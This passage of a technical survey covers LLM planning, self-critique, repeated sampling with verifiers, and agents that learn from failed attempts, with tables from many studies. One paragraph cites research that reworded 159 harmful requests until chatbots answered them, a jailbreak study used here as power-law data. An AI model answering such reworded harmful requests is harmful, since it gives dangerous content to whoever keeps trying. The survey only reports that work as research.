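| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

GPT-4 did worse on three of the four problems when it criticised its own answers. In graph colouring, it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. An outside verifier improved its results on all four, but GPT-4 often did about as well when it answered the same question again with no information about its earlier failures. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism matters little.

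If that were true in general, the clicks in the lock example would help no more than extra tries. The results for ordinary Blocksworld are evidence against this. Naming the first bad move raised GPT-4's success to 87%, compared with 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong and 68% when it gave fifteen fresh answers. With 100 puzzles, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

One possible reason is that a plan runs in order. If the fourth move is the first illegal one, the first three were at least legal, and the model can keep them. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix an error may create another, so the model learns much less from the feedback about what to keep. Feedback about partial progress seems to help most when the agent can keep the part that was right.

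In the most direct reply to the group, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, check its own Blocksworld plans with no outside help. Success rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a perfect verifier. For the best result, the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote.

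The improvement depended on how the researchers asked for the check. On a slightly harder set of puzzles, success rose from about 56% to 80% when their instructions gave the rules and told the model to go through the plan action by action, confirm that each was legal and write down the resulting state. In effect, the model was simulating the plan. Success barely changed when the researchers only asked it to check the plan and reason it through.

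This weakens the claim that models cannot check themselves, though the group's broader point about verification partly holds. The gains still came from reliable checking, which Bohnet and colleagues got from the model by giving it complete rules. A perfect verifier did clearly better on most of the harder problem sets. A much smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld.

Later models have also become much better at planning itself. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and tested models on them without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in 2026, solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per task.

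They then replaced every name with a random string, a change that had once cut language models' scores to almost zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight puzzle types from their structure alone, so familiarity may have helped it on those. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it had with the original names.

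These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only retrieve plans they have seen. However, the models used vastly more computing power than planners that often finish in seconds. Some of their planning may also be trial and error, since a reasoning model can try a sequence of moves in its written reasoning, find a fault and start again. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, so anyone relying on its plans would need a separate check to know which ones work.

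Some models now gain much more from outside help than others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested several models with and without a formal planning system. With the system, GPT-5.4 improved a great deal and solved every task in three of four sets. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of tasks with or without it.

In all of these planning tests, someone wrote down the rules in advance, including which actions are legal and what each one does. An agent that repairs a company's software or operates an unfamiliar website usually has no such description, and it cannot learn how a particular server will respond just by reasoning better. It has to find out by trying, and what it learns can then improve its lookahead.

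*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, by Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, describes an agent that extracts short facts after each attempt and keeps those that help it predict the environment. On the next attempt, it uses them to simulate its options a few moves ahead. In three text-based environments, including a game about crossing a frozen lake, it earned more reward than agents that only reacted or reflected on their failures, and more than agents that searched ahead without the collected facts.

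## How far does sampling many answers and checking them go?

In the planning tests above, GPT-4 often did about as well by answering a question again from scratch as by revising its last answer in response to criticism. Repeated sampling uses only fresh answers. A user draws $k$ answers to the same problem and keeps one that a verifier accepts. An answer can be a single number or the result of an agent's whole run, which may include dozens of edits.

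In plain sampling, each attempt is independent, so all of them can run at the same time. The model doesn't get better at the problem from one attempt to the next, so the outcome depends on its chance of success in a single attempt. Evolutionary search carries the best answer so far into the next round.

### The chance of at least one success

Call that chance $p$. If the $k$ attempts are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, as given in the first section. Researchers call this chance pass@k.

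Take a model that solves a problem only once in fifty tries, so that $p$ is 2%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one success. A second hundred attempts would raise that to 98%. Every 34 attempts or so halve the chance that the problem is still unsolved. (Someone who needs every attempt to succeed faces the opposite arithmetic, since $p^k$ shrinks as $k$ grows.)

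In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models of that time. Gemma 2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub, each attempt was a full agent run. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of these faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

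Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. However, the benchmark supplied the tests that identified the successful attempts, and a team with a newly reported fault would often have to write the tests itself.

### Why the average improves slowly

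DeepSeek's results fall well short of what the formula predicts. If every fault had been equally hard, with $p$ at 15.9%, five attempts would have solved 58% of them, and 250 attempts would have solved practically all.

However, some problems are much harder than others, so the average success rate overstates how much repeated attempts help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would be expected to solve 96% of them within ten attempts. Its success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of them. Repeated attempts add almost nothing on those 44 problems or on problems the model usually gets right.

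Brown and colleagues had noticed that average results followed a power law, a curve in which each further gain requires multiplying the number of attempts by the same factor. This was surprising because, under the formula, failure on any one problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that failure on each individual problem did fall exponentially. The power law came from averaging over problems with very different values of $p$.

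A standard way to describe such a spread is the Beta distribution, in which the share of problems near a given $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. A small $a$ means that a lot of problems have a $p$ close to zero. The average chance of failure after $k$ attempts is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a},$$

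where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the approximation holds for large $k$. So average failure shrinks roughly as $k^{-a}$.

The same result follows without the algebra. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved every problem whose $p$ is well above $1/k$, so the unsolved problems are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. If $p$ follows a Beta distribution, their share of all problems is proportional to $(1/k)^a$.

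On a single problem with $p$ at 2%, each halving of the chance of failure takes another 34 attempts. On a whole set of problems, each halving of the average failure rate multiplies the total number of attempts needed by four if $a = 1/2$, and by sixteen if $a = 1/4$.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the Beta distribution is only one example. Under mild conditions, average results follow a power law with exponent $a$ exactly when the share of problems near zero behaves like $p^{a-1}$. (Strictly, the law concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once most problems are solved.)

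An exception in their data supports the explanation. Earlier researchers had repeatedly reworded 159 harmful requests to try to get chatbots to answer them. For most models, the average failure rate followed a power law as attempts increased. For Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law. This was also the model that eventually answered every request within the budget, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

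### Problems that sampling doesn't solve

More attempts don't help if $p$ is zero, and Brown and colleagues seem to have found such a case. Pythia, a family of older models with little training on code, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. Strictly, 10,000 failures on a problem show only that $p$ is probably below 0.03%, but the difference doesn't matter to a user who can make only 10,000 attempts.

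Attempts can also share a mistake. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of customers by name, meaning surname, and the model nearly always takes this to mean first name. The attempts are still independent, as the formula requires, because the model draws each one separately. But $p$ is very small for this request, so anyone who uses the model's average success rate on other requests to estimate how many attempts it will need will get too low a number.

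Adding a second model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on the 128 mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them would have added five percentage points to coverage if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6. All 175 agent systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, failed on the same 26. Some of those may be impossible to solve as written, in which case more sampling would not help.

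### Having the right answer and choosing it

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the answers is right. But a user needs one answer, and without a good verifier they may not find the right one among dozens of wrong ones. On the mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When they picked an answer automatically, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

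*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, September 2026) examined why choosing among sampled answers goes wrong. It tested a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 441 hard geometry problems with numerical answers, most of which a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. Yue and Qu trained a second copy of the model to estimate whether a solution was right, then chose answers by a vote weighted by those estimates. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers only went from 37.9% to 38.0%.

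The extra coverage came largely from problems where the right answer turned up only once or twice, and there the vote hardly ever chose it:

| Times the right answer appears among 16 | Weighted vote chooses it | Highest-scoring single solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Twice | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| Three times or more | 75.6% | 67.7% |

Voting works against rare answers, so taking the highest-scoring solution does better on the first two rows. It still fails most of the time, because sixteen solutions often include a wrong one that looks more convincing than the right one. A larger sample contains more right answers, but also more wrong ones that look convincing. The researchers tried stronger verifiers, different training and mixtures of models, but none consistently closed the gap.

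Even the coverage figure may overstate the model's ability. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind 195 right answers without telling it that they were right. It accepted the reasoning in 12 cases and rejected it in 181. Human reviewers agreed with it on all 20 cases they checked, though about 12% of its rejections concerned facts that may have been visible in a diagram but missing from the text. The 195 answers were also a selected group, so the rejection rate doesn't carry over to all of the model's solutions. Still, it seems that many of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, and that a verifier requiring sound reasoning would have accepted far fewer.

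### A check that is wrong one time in a hundred

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a random 1% of the wrong ones. If $p$ is 2%, then 200 out of 10,000 answers are right, and the verifier accepts all of them along with 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones. So 200 of the 298 accepted answers, or 67%, are right.

Now take a harder problem, with $p$ at 0.1%. Ten of the 10,000 answers are right, and about 100 wrong ones pass alongside them, so an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. The verifier is exactly as good as before. In general, if it accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right with probability

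$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)},$$

and $k$ doesn't appear anywhere in this expression. More sampling makes it more likely that something passes, without making what passes any more likely to be right.

Iyengar combines the two effects into one formula. If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a right one after $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right), \qquad s = p + f(1-p),$$

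where $s$ is the chance that any given answer passes. For the verifier above, this gives:

| Attempts | $p$ = 2%: some answer is right | $p$ = 2%: chosen answer is right | $p$ = 0.1%: some answer is right | $p$ = 0.1%: chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 63.9% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 9.1% |

With ten attempts, the faulty verifier does almost no harm because it rarely accepts a wrong answer in so few tries, but by a thousand attempts it determines the result.

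A second verifier can catch wrong answers that the first accepts, but in practice verifiers' errors overlap, which limits the gain. If the second verifier also accepted 1% of wrong answers, and its errors were independent of the first's, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both. An accepted answer to the harder problem would then be right 91% of the time. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions, and a third of those answers fooled at least six of the eight. On those questions, a majority vote of nine calls to the judges did no better than a single call. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points of accuracy with 64 samples.

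The error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that the standard tests for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Presumably a better model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only in cases that the tests leave out. Wrong programs can pass this way even when the model makes no attempt to exploit a weak check. So a verifier that worked well with one model needs to be measured again with a newer one.

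### Dividing a budget

Anyone with a fixed budget has to decide which models to sample and how much to spend on sampling and on checking. Iyengar's SPLIT method, published in October 2026, uses a small set of problems with known answers to estimate how $p$ varies, how often the verifier errs and how much the errors overlap. It then predicts the success rate of each way of dividing the budget and picks the one with the highest predicted rate.

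On problems it had not seen, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as "always use the strongest model" or "check as much as possible", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

The software agents show that no single checking rule works for every number of attempts. With one attempt per fault, an agent solved 32.5% of faults. When a language model checked that attempt and discarded any repair it rated less than 50% likely to be right, the agent solved only 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were good and there was nothing to replace them with. Discarding doubtful repairs does help when there are several attempts. SPLIT used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two and a stricter one for four or more.

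Stopping at the first answer that passed also saved 5% to 25% of the budget on programming problems without lowering the success rate. In the model behind the formula above, the next answer to pass is no more likely to be right than the first.

SPLIT's main limitation is that it needs problems with known answers that resemble the new ones. Iyengar also used only previously published samples, mostly from models from 2024 or earlier, so the specific allocations are probably out of date even if the method is not.

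### One long run or many short ones

The money could also be spent on longer reasoning, which raises $p$, while sampling raises $k$. The cost test for planning applies here too, so a reasoning run that costs ten times as much as a quick answer is worthwhile only if it makes success more than ten times as likely. Longer reasoning has a further advantage if the verifier is faulty, because a higher $p$ makes an accepted answer more likely to be right.

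Some problems can be solved only by a long attempt. If an exit is fifty doors away, a search party whose members each give up after ten doors will not find it, however many of them there are. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove something similar for questions about whether points in a network are connected, where one long chain of reasoning can do the work of exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same tendency in long sequences of simple steps. At each turn, the researchers let a model without reasoning use as many tokens as its reasoning version did, to generate several answers and take a majority vote. The vote helped only slightly, while reasoning helped a great deal.

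Sampling works much better on shorter problems. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reported that many quick answers in parallel could beat one full reasoning run while taking far less time. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared two versions of a Qwen3 model of the same size, one that reasons and one that doesn't, on three sets of programming problems, and neither approach won consistently. On MBPP+, eight quick attempts came within 0.2 points of one reasoning attempt and used less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the reasoning attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and also faster. On LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and used about the same time and energy.

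A longer reasoning limit may help partly by letting the model finish. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, but that when two runs on the same problem disagreed, the shorter one was right 60% of the time. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) had already used a similar observation to choose between answers. It scored each answer by $c/\log l$, where $c$ is the number of votes for it and $l$ the length of the solutions behind it, and this beat a plain majority vote.

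A third option lets each attempt see the earlier ones, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent attempts did better. One of its three proposed explanations is that a model explores less after reading its previous answers. On competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining one answer beat independent attempts at every token budget, scoring about 0.49 to 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. Running several such refinements side by side did best. The two papers used different models and tasks, so they may both be right. Either way, independent attempts finish sooner.

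### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics with a proof checker is nearly ideal for sampling, because the checker hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. It also lets researchers test agents on problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, collected 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof.

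Five models each got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures. Each attempt was an agent run with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Over all its attempts it settled five:

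| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had between two and five attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded. If each attempt had had even a 2% chance, one would expect three or four successes.

The spread of $p$ across these problems looks much like the one that produces the power law. Two problems had a $p$ near one and were solved on the first attempt, a few were in between, and most were at or near zero. The cost per solution rose as a result. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three further solutions cost about $67,000 each.

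The later attempts could also run for longer, so those extra solutions don't show the effect of repetition alone. All four successes on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than the original $300 limit. One of the two successes on problem 1 came from the benchmark run. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the researchers had metered it at about half its eventual price, and they later disallowed the solution for being over budget.

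With a strict verifier, a model can fail even after finding a correct argument, because it may run out of money while turning the argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

These results were soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. *New Math from OpenAI*, a 2026 post on the blog thezvi, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and averaged three hours of computing per solution. That average excludes the computing used on failed attempts, so it can't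 be compared directly with Epoch's figures. Astra had tried and failed to solve twelve of the 17, at least five of them more than once. For those twelve, waiting two months for a stronger model probably achieved more than many further attempts with Astra would have.

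## Do agents learn from their own failed attempts?

A programmer who fails to fix a bug usually learns something about what went wrong, but plain sampling, in which an agent makes each attempt independently, carries nothing over to the next attempt. A language model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, do not change while an agent works. Anything the agent learns from a failure therefore has to reach the next attempt from outside the model, usually as text.

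Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, turns learning from failed attempts into a procedure. The agent attempts the task, and an evaluator, such as a test suite, checks whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The environment resets, and the agent tries again with that account in its context. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent writes that the error came from an import, so it had changed the wrong function.

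In Reflexion, an agent uses its account of a failed attempt when it retries the same task, but other methods carry lessons from one task to the next. ExpeL draws general insights from past attempts and can revise or delete those insights. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model keeps a single sheet of notes and rewrites it as it works. ACE keeps a playbook, and the online version of ACE only adds to it.

Lessons meant for similar tasks have had mixed results. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), Reflexion's accounts raised success in ALFWorld, the simulated household, from 31% to 49%. They made almost no difference in a simulated science laboratory (28.7% to 29.6%) or on a set of website tasks (44.6% to 46.4%). ExpeL produced no clear gain on any of the three.

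### Six attempts each

An agent may do better over six attempts than in one without learning anything, because even an agent with no memory gets six chances. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separated learning from the benefit of extra chances by giving every method the same number of attempts.

Bai and colleagues used two older sets of computer tasks. They ran 640 small web-page exercises from MiniWoB and 100 requests from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. For each task, all the methods shared one first attempt. If it failed, each method had up to five more attempts, with a reset before each. Every method except plain retry, which carried nothing over, updated its notes in its own way. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE were restricted to lessons from the current task or task family, so the results don't cover the original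 use of these two methods across different tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Tasks and model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet (adapted) | ACE (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
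| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45 | 51 | 46 | 59 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50 | 46 | 39 | 45 |

Every method beat plain retry in some rows and did worse in others. On WebShop, Reflexion gained 16 points with GPT-5.4 nano and lost 4 with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

The evidence is stronger for the gains than for the losses. Of the 18 comparisons with plain retry, four show a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero and two show such a loss, both for Dynamic Cheatsheet with GLM-4.7-FlashX. The intervals for the other twelve include zero. Reflexion's 4-point loss could be due to chance, since its interval runs from 12 points worse to 4 points better. With 18 comparisons, we would expect about one interval to exclude zero by chance alone.

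Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens. With GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, Reflexion recovered 27 of the 72 tasks that failed at first, and plain retry recovered 11, but Reflexion used 3.6 times as many tokens per task. Plain retry could have made more attempts with that many tokens, though they might not have closed the gap.

### How a lesson can make things worse

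In one WebShop task, the agent had to buy a foundation, a kind of make-up, in the shade MN4. It bought a product in that shade, but the attempt failed. The failure did not show whether the agent had picked the wrong product or missed some other option. With Reflexion, it tried a different product without selecting MN4. It then bought the original product in MN4 four more times, failing each time.

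A rough calculation shows how a useful method can lose to forgetting. Suppose a plain retry succeeds 20% of the time. An agent that writes an account of its failure gets the cause right 60% of the time. A right account raises its chance to 50% on every later attempt, and a wrong one lowers it to zero. After $k$ further attempts, the chances of success are

$$\underbrace{1-0.8^k}_{\text{plain retry}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{0.6\,(1-0.5^k)}_{\text{with the account}}.$$

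On the next attempt, the agent with the account has a 30% chance of success, compared with 20% for the agent without one. By the fifth attempt, its chance of having succeeded is 58%, compared with 67%, because it can never exceed 60%. An agent that follows its account for two attempts and then ignores it for three does better than both, at 72%. Real agents can revise a wrong account after the next failure, so a wrong account usually hurts them less than this.

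Code from a failed attempt can be worth keeping even without a summary of the attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a system that stops coding agents when a run seems likely to fail. Its developers first tried summarising the stopped run for the next attempt, but the summary led the new attempt to stick to the old reasoning. They then passed on only the edited code, which the agent could inspect, keep or throw away. This worked better than starting from nothing.

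### How often should an agent read its notes?

Bai and colleagues also tested how much the agent should rely on its reflections. They used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The agent wrote reflections after each failure, but the harness withheld them from each new attempt with a fixed probability.

In ALFWorld, an agent that always saw its reflections had solved 76.1% of the tasks by its third attempt and solved no more after that. An agent that never saw its reflections had solved 67.2% by then but kept improving, and reached 74.6% by the sixth. Withholding reflections a quarter of the time gave the best final result, 81.3%. On HotPotQA, the agent that always saw its reflections led by a point or two in the middle attempts and finished one point behind.

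These curves have the shape the calculation predicts, but most of the differences are too small to be sure of. On HotPotQA, a difference of one point is a single question. The only clear result was in ALFWorld, where withholding the reflections a quarter of the time beat never showing them, averaged over the six attempts.

Part of the benefit may have come simply from trying different actions. The agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 38% of its later ALFWorld attempts when it couldn't see its reflections, and in 11% when it could. None of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, but about four in five attempts with a changed sequence also failed.

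Bai and colleagues then built VEX², a scheduler that plans how to use the remaining attempts. After each failure, a language model reads the history, lists different approaches and divides the attempts among them. In the foundation task, it gave three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to checking the original product's options and none to repeating the same purchase. On the next attempt, the agent kept the shade MN4, chose another product and succeeded.

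VEX² did better than plain retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and 8 to 17 on WebShop, although both gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be chance. With GPT-5.4 nano, it was only about a point ahead of Reflexion on each set. On MiniWoB, it used roughly 2.5 to 4 times as many tokens as plain retry. Because the agent received the whole text and could ignore the suggested allocation of attempts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing them up.

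### Repeating the call that just failed

Agents can also get stuck within a single run. When a command fails, the harness normally leaves it in the context, followed by the error message, so that the model can see what not to do. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Seeing the failed command and its error made all six more likely to write the same command again. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

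To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had been received. About 83% of the effect remained. Language models tend to copy text already in their context, and here that tendency had more influence than the information in the error message.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks, with different ways of handling a failed command:

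| What the harness does with a failed command | Tasks solved | Failed commands that repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the command and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Keeps both and adds an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| Replaces the command with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Blocks the model from writing the same command again | 42% | 8% |

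Deleting the failure led to the most repeated mistakes because the model always took its most likely next word. With the failure gone, it was back in the situation that had produced the mistake, so it made the same mistake again. A model that samples its words at random would not be bound to repeat it.

The two changes that clearly targeted copying, describing the failure and blocking the command, reduced repetition without increasing the number of tasks solved. This model often wrote ordinary prose where a command was needed, and no change to the record of failures fixes that. The instruction not to repeat raised success, but the experiment could not identify why.

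The effect may be weaker in larger models. Gumaan tested one family, SmolLM2, at three sizes, and the bigger models showed a weaker effect on the office tasks, though no model in the study had more than 1.7 billion parameters. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the general problem by giving each step an error rate of $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean context and a higher rate, $\varepsilon_1$, when a failed attempt is still in the context. Gumaan reports that a fit to software-repair data put $\varepsilon_1$ at about seven times $\varepsilon_0$. At that ratio, if $\varepsilon_0$ is 1%, a twenty-step attempt succeeds 82% of the time in a clean context but only 23% of the time with a failed attempt still there.

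### Another chance or a better chance

Extra attempts make an agent more likely to succeed at least once, even if it learns nothing from them. If it does learn, a single attempt with its notes should be more likely to succeed than one without them. Ideally, the improvement should also appear on tasks the agent has not seen, after the notes have stopped changing.

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), two runs of an agent with identical memory differed by 5.7 points in how many tasks they solved within a budget. The paper therefore also reports success per attempt on 56 tasks for which the agent had learned a skill. The average rose from 17.4% to 21.9%, but 14 tasks improved and 7 got worse, a split that chance alone would produce about one time in five. The evidence is stronger for one task, run 16 times per set-up, which the agent solved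 7 times with its initial memory and 15 times with what it had learned.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a strong model. Its system attempts each task several times, compares the successful attempts with the failed ones, and records a decision and the conditions where it applies. Comparing attempts makes it easier to tell a bad strategy from a good one carried out badly. The system then merges the new lesson with related ones in memory.

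GPT-5.6 Sol's average success per attempt rose from 64.2% to 72.9% on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and from 81.5% to 88.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Weaker models improved by similar amounts. On WebArena, two earlier memory methods barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate.

When Song and colleagues added every lesson to an agent's memory without merging or removing any, its performance improved at first, then fell below that of the agent with no memory. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing condensed lessons with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower success. Evidence that an agent has learned should therefore include a test of whether the content of its lessons matters.

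### Agents that run experiments

An agent can learn more from a trial if it designs the trial to answer a question. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, tested this with physics puzzles. In one, the agent has to drop a ball onto a catapult so that it flings another ball to a target. The agent can trace where the ball would land before dropping it. A second model reads records of past puzzles and writes a limited set of skills and common mistakes. The researchers then froze this set and tested it on new puzzles.

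In one new puzzle, the target was at position 3.50. Following its notes, the agent tried a low drop, and the traced ball landed at 4.78. It raised the drop, and the ball landed at −0.92, behind the catapult. According to its notes, a jump like this marks a region where small changes have erratic effects, and the midpoint is the next drop to try. The agent tried it, and the ball landed at 3.29. That was close enough for the agent to commit, and it solved the puzzle.

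Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of the new catapult puzzles when it could experiment but had no notes, and 83% with notes. On another hard type of puzzle, its success rose from 20% to 96%. GPT-6 Astra improved from 6% to 100% on one type and from 0% to 76% on the other. This is learning in the stricter sense, since the notes were fixed and the puzzles were new. However, the new puzzles used the same apparatus as the old ones, and the notes included specific starting positions. Notes from easier types of puzzle helped less, raising Sonnet's success on the catapult from 11% to 44%.

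The notes did not replace experimenting. Averaged over the two types, Sonnet solved 19% of the puzzles with the notes alone, 45% when it could also reason at length, and 91% when it could run its own experiments. What it had learned mostly helped it choose better trials.

*SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, found that such notes help most when the model already succeeds some of the time, because a weak model records little worth saving and a strong one has little left to gain. Wrong beliefs in the notes carry over to later tasks, just as useful skills do. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) restarted agents on a screw puzzle beyond their reach, with no history, their normal history, or a structured account of the failure. None of the 126 retries succeeded, so the experiment could not show which kind of memory was best.

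### Turning failures into training data

All of these methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. Failures can also supply examples for training the model, so that the lesson becomes part of it. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this one mistake at a time. After a failure, the agent writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. The system uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that it can attach to the model or remove. The agent then retries the task with the adapter attached, and the system keeps the adapter for similar tasks.

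On GAIA, a set of research questions, the adapter method raised the success rate of Qwen3.6 27B from 38.8% to 55.8%, using an average of 2.1 attempts. Three plain attempts raised it by 10.9 points, and the agent needed six plain attempts to match the adapter method. Adapters from easy questions also raised success on harder, unseen questions by 10.5 points. Some of the gain may still come from having another chance, because the system attaches an adapter only after a first failure and falls back on a plain retry if that fails too. Attaching an adapter meant for a different kind of task made the agent perform worse than having none.

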